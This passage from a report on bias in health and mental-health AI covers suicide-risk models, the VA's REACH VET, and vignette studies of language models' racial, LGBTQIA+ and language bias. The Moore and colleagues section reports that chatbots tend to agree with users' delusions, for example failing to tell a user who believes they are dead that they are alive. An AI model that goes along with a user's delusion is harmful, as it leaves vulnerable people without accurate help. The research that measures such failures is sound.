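| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
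| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. The study is better known for a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which came from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, data that no real model would have in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

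Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This evidence is unusually strong because the algorithm was in use, the samples were large and changing the label removed most of the bias. It mostly concerned physical illness, but psychiatric services can make the same mistake if they treat past use of care as a measure of need.

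### Suicide-risk models

Suicide deaths depend less on who gets treatment than costs do, but they are so rare that it is hard to measure a model's accuracy in small groups. Yates Coley's team at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, built two models to predict death by suicide within 90 days of a mental-health visit and tested them on about seven million visits across seven health systems. Both models were less accurate for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native people, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021). The table gives results for the simpler model. Sensitivity is the share of visits followed by suicide that the model placed in the top 10% of risk.

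| Patients | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 62.2% (59.2–65.0%) |
| Race not recorded | 5.71 | 27.5% (21.0–34.7%) |
| Black | 0.56 | 10.0% (0–23.0%) |

The model failed equal opportunity by a wide margin. A lower suicide rate among Black patients could explain part of the gap, since fewer members of a low-risk group cross a shared threshold. But Hispanic patients also had a fairly low rate, 1.18 per 10,000, and the models worked well for them. Patients with no recorded race had the highest rate, and the model still missed most of the visits that preceded their deaths. An auditor who excluded these patients because their race was unknown would miss one of the model's worst failures.

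The figure for Black patients is very uncertain because it represents about three visits out of 30, and those visits may involve fewer than ten people, since one patient can make several visits before dying. Still, even the top of the range, 23%, is far below the figure for white patients. The team built these models for research and recommended that developers test such models in every racial and ethnic group before use.

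Models that predict suicide attempts have produced more reassuring results. *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity* (Papini, Hsin, et al., 2023), a study also conducted at Kaiser Permanente, found that the model performed well across racial and ethnic groups (as reported by Healio, 2023). Attempts are much more common than deaths, so developers have more cases from each group to train a model on. But an attempt usually enters the records only if the person reaches a hospital or tells a clinician, so a model can look accurate for a group whose attempts often go unrecorded.

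The hospital model that needed fewer screenings per suicide attempt among Black patients than among white ones also maintained its performance across demographic groups among 77,973 patients, according to *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*. The model ran in real time on live hospital records, a harder test than most models face. However, *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* points out that only 85 of those patients had an attempt that counted in the analysis, and that the sample had no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients. With so few cases spread across the groups, the analysis could miss a substantial racial gap.

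Differences between men and women may be more consistent. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* re-examined models for three groups of patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts: 1.2 million general outpatients, 13,098 people in psychiatric emergency care and 7,825 psychiatric inpatients. The models generally worked better for men than for women, though the researchers call the evidence of this gap modest. Racial differences varied in direction by setting and were clearer when the researchers also split patients by sex. Among outpatients, for example, predictions were better for white men than for white or Hispanic women on every measure, including sensitivity and positive predictive value.

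In the 2026 study *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, some models identified none of the Black patients who attempted suicide. The study describes this as unfair treatment in line with earlier research. But the result proves little, because the primary-care test data contained only one such patient, for whom sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%, and the mental-health data contained twelve. The Kaiser Permanente results are a much better reason to worry about the same problem.

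### REACH VET and women veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model called REACH VET to decide which patients to contact about suicide risk. *Veteran Suicide Prevention Algorithm Favors White Men* (Glantz, 2024), an investigation for the news organisation The Fuller Project, reported that the model considered 61 variables and gave priority to divorced or widowed men but to no group of women. The variables did not include military sexual trauma or violence by a partner, both of which raise suicide risk among women veterans.

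VA officials replied that men still had a much higher suicide rate, although the rate among women was rising faster. Matthew Miller, who directed the department's suicide-prevention work, said that sexual trauma and partner violence were not among the strongest predictors, according to Air Force Times' *Senator seeks to overhaul VA suicide prevention algorithm favoring men* (2024).

Both replies can be true and the model can still work poorly for women. If men are at greater risk, an accurate model will flag a larger share of them. But because most veterans are men, a variable that matters mainly for women will barely improve overall accuracy, even if it would greatly help to identify the women at risk.

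Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women have experienced sexual trauma and have a 1% risk of suicide, while the other 900 have a 0.1% risk, and that staff contact anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.5%. A model without the trauma variable gives every woman the average risk of 0.19% and flags none, yet the 100 women with a history of trauma account for more than half of the expected suicides. The scores are calibrated for women as a group, much as they were for the borrowers with thin credit files.

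Glantz's investigation shows that the VA's REACH VET model could miss women at risk, but not how often it did. A list of variables isn't enough to tell how many women the model missed, and other entries in their records might have partly made up for the omitted variables. The criticism was a good reason to test REACH VET for equal opportunity, particularly because the model was already in use.

The VA promised to check the next version for "performance and bias" before using it, according to *Lawmakers Looking to Make VA Overhaul Suicide Prevention Algorithm that Favored Men* (2024). *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the VA launched REACH VET 2.0 in 2025, adding sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors and removing race and ethnicity. The new risk factors address the complaint about women, but the effect of removing race is harder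 to predict. The original treated being a white man as a sign of risk (Government Executive, 2025), so removing race could move other veterans up the list. It could also make the scores less accurate, as happened with the bowel-cancer model. The VA could settle both points by publishing the share of later suicide attempts that each version flagged for each sex and racial group.

### Prescriptions in Utrecht and children in Wales

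Researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands found a gender gap in a model that predicted repeat prescriptions of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that can cause dependence. Bobkov, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence*, report a disparate impact value of 0.793 in favour of men, just below the four-fifths threshold. Disparate impact is calculated in the same way as the adverse impact ratio, so in groups of equal size, the model made the favourable prediction for about 79 women for every 100 men.

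The researchers then used reweighing, the method Alcarva used to make some past borrowers count more than others when training a credit model. It significantly reduced the gap, and balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates for patients with and without the outcome, fell only from 0.834 to 0.830. It is hard to say whether this made the model fairer. The ratio measures demographic parity, which ignores whether men and women had different needs. A repeat prescription is also not clearly good for the patient, since it may continue a useful treatment or prolong a dependence. And because the label records what doctors prescribed, equal predictions could still repeat poor prescribing for both sexes. Bobkov and colleagues give no margin of error for the ratio and do not describe any clinical use of the model.

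In *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025) linked Welsh health, education and social-care records for 26,820 children aged 10 to 17. They wanted to help social workers decide which children to refer to a specialist. Their best model, which combined many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.75. In the 20% of the data they set aside to test fairness, it identified none of the Black children with a recorded mental-health problem.

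A sensitivity of zero is the worst possible failure of equal opportunity, but the test data contained few children from most ethnic minorities. If there were only five Black children with a recorded problem, a model that normally finds 30% of such children would miss all five about one time in six. The model also missed many children in every other group. Its developers had not given extra weight to children with problems, who were outnumbered by those without. They had done so for a simpler model, logistic regression, which struck a better balance between missed cases and false alarms. Lowering the first model's threshold might therefore find some of the Black children it missed.

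Both models were also somewhat more likely to recognise problems in boys than in girls. This may be partly because 21.3% of boys had a recorded problem, compared with 18.4% of girls. Crowley and colleagues concluded that their models showed significant bias, but that establishing the differences between ethnic groups would require larger and more diverse data. The models were prototypes that no social worker used.

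### Detecting depression from speech and text

Some models look for signs of depression in people's words or voices. Zheng and Zhang (2025) explain in *Psychiatry in the age of AI* that people with depression may speak more slowly, in a flatter tone and with more negative words. A developer who trains a model on these signs assumes they mean much the same in everyone.

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key Language Markers of Depression on Social Media Depend on Race*, compared posts by Black and white Americans who had also reported their symptoms of depression. White people with more severe depression used words such as "I" and "me" more often, but there was no such link among Black people. Earlier research had treated this pattern as a general sign of depression. Models predicted its severity fairly well for white people and poorly for Black people, even when the researchers trained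 them only on posts by Black people.

The usual remedy for poor accuracy in a minority group is to collect more data from it, but these models had similar amounts of data for each group. The signs developers know how to extract from social media may reveal less about depression in Black users, who may express it differently or choose not to express it there.

Studies of speech have so far used much smaller samples than studies of medical records. *FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan et al., 2026) tested two small AI models on 275 recorded interviews and on 44 coaching sessions with 11 people. The models used transcripts and measurements of voice and facial movement to label each person as depressed or not. On the interviews, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision was right 80.4% of the time and Qwen2-VL only 33.9%, which is worse than random guessing. Qwen2-VL showed larger gaps between men and women, and Phi-3.5-Vision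 showed larger gaps between racial groups.

The attempted corrections show why an auditor should never report a fairness measure alone. When Chiang and colleagues told Qwen2-VL to ignore gender and race and to apply the same standards to everyone, it achieved perfect equal opportunity on the interviews but became much less accurate. Another correction penalised a model during training for relying on features associated with a protected trait. The model then gave everybody the same label, which eliminated the gap between groups but left the model with no clinical value. On the coaching sessions, some corrections made the models' reasoning more consistent but increased racial bias. The experiments had so few participants that the size of any gap is uncertain, and they did not involve a tool in clinical use.

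High accuracy in published studies is weak evidence that such models would work for everyone. Bobkov and colleagues describe a speech model that was 94.1% accurate among 270 participants, but its developers never tested it on people from elsewhere. A South Korean model that used medical records and clinicians' notes had an AUC of 0.946 in the original data but only 0.616 in a separate group of 4,391 patients. If a model's performance drops that much between two groups of patients in the same country, nobody should assume that it will work equally well across languages or ethnic groups.

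### Telling a biased model from a biased diagnosis

Most of these studies judge a model by comparing its output with medical records. Underdiagnosis in those records can hide a model's bias, as an earlier example showed, and biased records can also make a fair model look biased.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are depressed. Clinicians diagnose exactly those 100 in group A. In group B they diagnose the right 100 but also 50 people who are not depressed. A model flags 60% of the depressed people and 10% of everyone else in both groups. It therefore flags 60 of the 100 diagnosed people in group A (60%) but only 65 of the 150 in group B (43%). An auditor who took the diagnoses as correct would report that the model under-detects depression in group B, although it flags the same share of depressed people in both groups. If the developer closed the gap by lowering group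 B's threshold, the model would flag more people in that group who are not depressed.

The Welsh study contains a possible sign of underdiagnosis. Children with no record of dental checks or immunisations were less likely to have a recorded mental-health problem, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that quirks of the data, protective factors or chance might explain this. Another possibility is that families who rarely see a dentist or nurse also rarely see a psychiatrist, so their children's problems go undiagnosed. A model trained on those records would learn to predict lower risk for children who have little contact with services.

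Separating the two kinds of bias requires a measure of illness that does not come from the same clinicians. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results, but there is no blood test for depression, so the measure would have to come from the interviews described earlier, with a random sample from each group. If the interviewers have not seen the patients' records or the model's scores, comparing the interviews with the records will reveal bias in diagnosis, and comparing them with the model's flags will reveal bias in the model. The interviewers would need to work in the patients' own languages and check that their questions meant the same thing in each group, or they could reintroduce the bias they were meant to detect. Self-report questionnaires, like the one used to label Chiang and colleagues' interviews, avoid the clinician's judgement but have the same weakness.

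Comparing several labels that a service already has takes fewer resources. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the choice between costs and illness as the label, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The tool is designed to show which label would produce the least bias before anyone builds a full model. But it can only compare the labels it is given. If the diagnosis, the prescription and the referral all depend on whether the same clinician noticed that a patient was depressed, all three may leave out the same people.

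Health services could record whom they assessed as well as whom they diagnosed. In the Welsh records, a child counted as having a problem if a doctor had diagnosed one, or if the child had received specialist mental-health care or was waiting for it, so the label mixes illness with access to care. If the records listed referrals, assessments and diagnoses separately, an auditor could check whether a group with few recorded problems was healthier or just less likely to reach a specialist.

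## Evidence of bias in language models used for mental health

An auditor can compare a suicide-risk score with what later happened to the patient, but there is rarely a record of what someone did with a chatbot's advice. Researchers therefore mostly test language models for bias with vignettes, as they do in lending.

### How a vignette test works

A vignette test in mental health starts with a short written case, such as one describing a person who has lost weight, sleeps badly and avoids friends. The researchers write several versions that differ only in one detail, such as "Black" instead of "white". They send each version to the model in a new conversation, ideally several times, because its answers to the same question can vary. They then record something countable from each answer, such as the diagnosis or whether the model advised urgent care, and compare the results across versions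 of the same case.

If a model's answers differ consistently when only one detail of a case changes, that detail caused the difference. Studies of real patients can rarely establish this, because real patients differ in many ways at once. But the test can't show why the model reacted to the detail, and some reactions are reasonable. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama on a case of obsessive-compulsive disorder with and without a history of trauma. All four still rated obsessive-compulsive disorder as the most likely diagnosis, but adding sexual trauma raised their ratings for post-traumatic stress disorder from about 1 to between 5 and 6, on a scale that went up to 7. A clinician might also consider that diagnosis after learning of the trauma, whereas a patient's race is a much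 weaker reason to change a diagnosis.

Researchers must also decide whether to state a person's group outright or imply it through a name or other clue. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models not to react to explicit labels, so a model might pass a test that states the patient's race and fail one that only hints at it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses both methods for this reason. GPT-4 Turbo showed the opposite weakness as a mortgage underwriter, treating Black applicants worst when the prompt stated their race.

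Advice is harder to score than a diagnosis. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers removed every clue to identity from emotional-support conversations, then added a race, gender, age, religion or income level. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the replies for qualities such as empathy and helpfulness. One measure of unfairness is the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. That gap tends to grow by chance as researchers compare more groups, and GPT-4.1 may have biases of its own.

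### Race and the ambiguous case

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for medicine, on ten psychiatric cases. Each case came in three versions, which left out the patient's race, implied it, or stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 answers for bias. Diagnoses changed little, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. Among the five conditions covered, bias was greatest for schizophrenia, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*.

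The study is too small to measure the size of the problem. Each combination of model, case and version had one scored answer, so ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of race. The two raters judged bias by comparing the versions, and their expectations could have influenced the scores. Because no version described a white patient, some of the changes might have resulted from mentioning any race at all.

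Treatment, though, would plausibly vary more than diagnosis. A case with textbook symptoms may have only one reasonable diagnosis but several reasonable treatments, which leaves more room for the patient's race to influence the answer.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,152 cases, written to vary how much room they left for judgement. Half clearly met the criteria for anorexia, while the other half could also suggest depression or something else. The patients described differed in gender, race, age, income, fluency in English and whether they lived in a city. Each model had to name a single diagnosis without explaining it. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, and two versions each of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

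In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients, 25.4% of white patients and 7.4% of Latino patients. Poorer patients were also less likely than richer ones to be diagnosed with anorexia, which fits the stereotype that eating disorders affect affluent white girls.

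In the study by McCalla and colleagues, Black patients received a diagnosis of depression 2.5 times as often as white patients. McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were over six times more likely to receive it, but that figure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds for one group by the odds for another and can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages.

Some of the detailed results are hard to explain by race and gender alone. In 720 answers about white women with ambiguous symptoms, no model diagnosed depression. Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that white men had, so the overall excess of depression diagnoses among Black patients came entirely from women. Ten models from five developers would be unlikely to share such an odd pattern, and one possible cause is that the symptoms differed between groups. McCalla and colleagues report that the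 clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but their examples of ambiguous wording vary a good deal. One describes patients who seem preoccupied with what they eat, and another describes a patient who denies this. All 1,152 cases are public, so other researchers can check whether every group got the same mixture of symptoms.

If the results hold up, a test that uses only textbook cases will understate bias. Requiring a single diagnosis may have exaggerated the bias, because a model that could list several might have given both anorexia and depression for every patient. However, some automated intake systems do require a single category.

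### Sexual orientation and gender identity

The largest of these tests comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, as Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports. They compared the answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's answer to the same case without a background. The models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental-health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

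In *New Model, Old Risks?*, the same team (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) retested 500 cases on GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, compared with 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups with GPT-4o.

Depression and suicidal thoughts are more common among LGBTQIA+ people, which could justify some extra screening, but a model that recommends screening in every case is not using the details of the case. A patient with a broken wrist could face questions about their mental health because they mentioned a partner, and might mention less next time. Without the doctors' baseline, the researchers could have shown only that recommendations differed between groups, not that the models recommended too many assessments.

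In ordinary conversation, the differences seem to be subtler. Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, took 50 questions that people had sent to an online counselling site about problems such as anxiety, depression and break-ups. They submitted each question to ChatGPT 5.3 as written, with an added sentence saying the writer was straight, and with one saying the writer was, for example, a lesbian or transgender. They ran each version three times, for 450 responses in all.

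The answers were about equally complete and supportive. When the writer was LGBTQIA+, however, ChatGPT was much more likely to mention the person's identity and to assume, without evidence, that it was related to the problem. In one question, a person feels alone and regrets pushing loved ones away. A reply that attributes the loneliness to being a lesbian may send the conversation in the wrong direction, even if every sentence is kind. ChatGPT did not react the same way to every statement about sexual orientation, as the control version with a straight writer shows. Still, the coders could see the writer's identity in many of the replies they judged. They also counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three runs, which makes occasional lapses look more common than they were.

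### Stigma towards diagnoses and differences between languages

A model can also treat people worse if they have a mental illness. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) adapted an American survey that describes a person with schizophrenia, depression, alcohol dependence or only everyday worries, then asks questions such as whether the respondent would work closely with that person or expect them to be violent. They put the questions to GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2, with instructions that summarised good practice in therapy.

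GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75% of the time. All the models except the smallest Llama gave more such answers about alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than about depression. The models gave none about the person with everyday worries. Every model always declined to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a model's survey answers may not predict how it treats a user, so they ran a second experiment with messages that a person in difficulty might send. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to signs of mania almost every time, but to delusions only about 45% of the time. When a message came from someone who believed they were dead, none of the models said that the sender was alive. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the messages overall.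 Five commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately to about half, though the researchers could test each chatbot on only ten messages.

The second experiment is stronger evidence of unequal service because it measures what the user would receive. It used only two messages for each symptom, so different wording could change the exact percentages a lot. But delusions pose a particular problem for chatbots, which tend to agree with their users. An average score across all users would hide this problem if people with delusions were a small minority.

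The language of a conversation can also bias a model's responses. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3-32B the same material in English and Chinese. Both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on most questionnaires about mental illness. Some of those questionnaires ask what the public thinks, so higher scores may partly reflect real attitudes in China. The results on practical tasks are more worrying. GPT-4o recognised 46.6% of stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, and both models underestimated the severity of depression in social-media posts more often in Chinese.

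A service that offered help only above a certain severity would therefore miss more people who wrote in Chinese, which is a failure of equal opportunity. But Xu and Hu translated the conversations and posts from English, and people who write about their distress in Chinese may describe it differently. Someone who complains mainly of headaches and tiredness could fare worse than the results from translated posts suggest. Researchers would need original Chinese posts, rated by Chinese-speaking clinicians, to find out.

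### Simulated patients and real populations

A developer who wants to test a chatbot or train new counsellors may ask a language model to play the patients. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested how closely such patients resemble the public. The study described people with 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, and asked the models to fill in several questionnaires as each person would. One was the PHQ-8, which scores eight symptoms of depression for a total from 0 to 24. Each combination was described in two ways, and each model responded to each description 30 times, giving 28,800 simulated responses.

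The individual responses were plausible. A diagnosis of major depression requires either low mood or a loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients with elevated scores had at least one. But when Keough compared group averages with those in a large American health survey, every group he could check scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. The table adds those differences to the survey averages.

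| Group | Average in the survey | Average in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 |

Overall, 18.2% of the simulated patients reached the score at which a clinician would consider treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. The errors also changed the differences between groups. Black adults in the survey scored slightly higher than white adults, but in the simulation that gap disappeared or reversed in two models and shrank in the other two. The gap in scores between low-income and high-income groups more than doubled. Bias does not explain all of that increase, because the descriptions of poor patients also said they were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme, and poor adults on Medicaid average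 5.52 in the survey.

The survey data run from 2005 to 2018, and depression has since become more common. Every difference was about a point smaller when measured against figures from 2021 to 2023, but none disappeared.

Keough's simulation shows what the models default to when given a person's group but no symptoms. A chatbot in use is told what is wrong, so these results don't show that it would exaggerate a real patient's depression. They matter most to anyone who uses simulated patients in place of real ones. A company that tested its screening tool on simulated patients would expect far too many positive results. It might also conclude, because the simulated groups hardly differed, that the tool treated Black and white people alike. Reading a sample of the cases would not reveal the problem, since nearly all look reasonable.

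### Who asks, and how

People can also describe the same illness to a model in different ways. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 19 cases in three versions, as a clinician's notes on a patient, a relative's description of a loved one, and a person's account of their own troubles. They paired each version with five questions, such as what the model would recommend or whether any medication would help. They gave every combination three times to each of 41 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and collected 35,055 responses.

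Many models answered clinicians as a colleague would in a consultation, and gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, models were also more likely to suggest options they had rated unsuitable in a separate task, though usually with conditions. A person who asks "are there any meds?" may therefore get a worse suggestion than one who asks what to do.

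The study did not test for demographic bias, and Flathers and colleagues set no correct answers because experts disagree about many of the treatments. Simpler advice may be what a patient needs. The design also can't separate the effect of who is asking from the effect of how they write. The clinician's version uses terms such as "anhedonia", the loss of pleasure, while the patient's version has missing apostrophes and misspelt words. If writing style caused part of the difference, people with less education or weaker English could get less detailed advice without ever mentioning their background, which would resemble disparate impact in lending. A further test could separate the two effects by giving the models a prompt from a patient who writes like a clinician.

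The choice of model and the instructions it is given can affect a depression rating more than the patient does. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 openly available models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, rate depression in 189 recorded interviews. Lin combined the models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters". The choice of model accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%. Changing the answer letters, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

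Comparisons between groups were just as unreliable. Women in the interviews reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, 16% of the raters rated men as more depressed, and 14% produced a statistically significant difference between the sexes. An auditor could find bias against women, bias against men or no bias, depending on the prompt. Like a lender, a clinic therefore needs to test the exact combination of model and prompt it plans to use.

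Some of this can be fixed. When Lin reset each rater's threshold using 40 people whose questionnaire scores were known, typical accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%.

### Newer models and real patients

Developers replace their models faster than researchers can publish tests of them. The newest model Moore and colleagues tested dates from November 2024, and McCalla and colleagues left out GPT-5 and Gemini. Of the demographic tests of mental-health advice described here, the one by Callihoo and colleagues used the most recent model, ChatGPT 5.3, in March 2026. Flathers and colleagues covered a much wider range of models but did not compare demographic groups.

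Tests in other areas of medicine suggest that recent models often treat groups much alike. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant differences by race in GPT-5's accuracy when diagnosing written radiology cases. It found a few small differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could be due to chance given the 108 comparisons made. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested very slightly more invasive dental treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for white patients. Vohra and Ravikiran's test of names, which covered medical triage as well as lending, found no racial differences in even newer models.

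Mental-health advice may not have improved as much. GPT-5 showed no racial gap in radiology, yet it recommended mental-health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels. The two tests involved different groups and different kinds of decision. A scan report contains findings that point to a diagnosis, but deciding whether someone in an emergency department needs a psychological assessment is largely a matter of judgement, as in the ambiguous eating-disorder cases.

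None of these studies links unequal answers to unequal health. Unequal answers would affect health only if users followed the worse advice, or clinicians accepted it, and this changed how well people recovered. The Mount Sinai team planned to test models in hospitals to measure their effects, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Randomised trials of therapy chatbots could also provide evidence if they were large enough to compare groups. Moore and colleagues describe a trial in which a chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms more than being on a waiting list did. But the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians checked every message the chatbot sent. Its results therefore don't cover people who use a chatbot without a clinician watching, or those who Moore and colleagues' tests suggest are most at risk from a bad answer.

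## What borrowers, patients and professionals consider fair

Campaigners for compulsory audits speak for borrowers and patients, and researchers have begun to ask both groups for their own views. Most people want someone to check AI systems that make decisions about them. But many reject the fairness measures auditors use, and they often disagree about what should replace those measures.

### Public support for testing

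The most direct evidence that the public wants audits is an American poll from May 2026. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports that 66% of adults favoured testing AI systems for racial and gender bias before companies could use them in hiring, housing and lending, including 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

The poll may overstate how firmly people hold this view. A civil-rights coalition commissioned it, the respondents had volunteered for an online panel, and the question mentioned no drawback, such as a delay to a more accurate model. Answers also depended on the wording. More people, 75%, wanted companies to prove that their systems do not discriminate, which a company could hardly do without a test.

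The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports on a British survey, run with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, that asked a random sample of 3,513 people about AI in both lending and mental health. The institutes included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents could choose several benefits and concerns for each use of AI.

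| | Models that assess loan repayment | Mental-health chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of them | 24% | 25% |
| Benefit: faster | 58% | 50% |
| Benefit: less likely than professionals to discriminate | 44% | 27% |
| Benefit: more accurate than professionals | 30% | 7% |
| Most common concern | Ignoring individual differences (59%) | Loss of human contact (68%) |
| Second | Relying too much on technology (57%) | Not knowing that no human is replying (63%) |
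| Third | Unclear decisions (54%) | Misleading advice (62%) |

On average, respondents thought the benefits of loan models outweighed the concerns, though by a smaller margin than in a survey two years earlier. They were more negative about mental-health chatbots, which 63% found concerning and 36% found beneficial. Three-quarters had never heard of either technology, which means many were reacting to a short description.

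Among the public, 44% expected credit models to discriminate less than bank staff do. The most common worry was that a model would overlook an applicant's individual circumstances. An audit that compares average results for men and women can't show whether this happens, because a model can treat both groups alike on average and still misjudge someone with an unusual job or history.

The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that people were averse to AI assessing whether someone would fail to repay a loan. But respondents chose between pairs of uses, so someone could prefer cancer detection to loan scoring and still think loan scoring worthwhile.

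Attitudes also varied between groups. People on low incomes saw less net benefit in most uses of AI than better-off people, even after the Ada Lovelace Institute allowed for age, education and other differences. Black and Asian respondents were more likely than average to see mental-health chatbots as beneficial, but also more likely to worry about facial recognition in policing, though only 198 Black people took part. In the United States, Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* found that more women (72%) than men (56%) were uncomfortable with AI choosing a diagnosis or treatment plan in hospital. Older Americans were more uncomfortable than younger ones with the use of AI in loan decisions.

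Many people still use chatbots for support. Only 7% of the British respondents had used a dedicated mental-health chatbot, but Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, which covers AI chatbots more broadly, reports use by 42% of men and 33% of women. Two-thirds of users found the chatbots beneficial, and 24% cited long waits for mental-health services as a reason for using them. Someone on a waiting list may reasonably accept a flawed chatbot, but might not accept one that gives worse advice to their group than to others.

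The British survey also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI in general. Laws and regulation were the most common answer, at 72%, up from 62% two years earlier, followed by a way to appeal against decisions (65%) and information about how the system had reached them (61%). Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, but the question left out how many more people a simpler, explainable model might wrongly refuse. TechRound reported another poll by the institute, in which people wanted oversight before a system's launch and during its use. These answers support independent checking, but they don't show which comparisons the public would want an auditor to make.

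### Lay people choose the test

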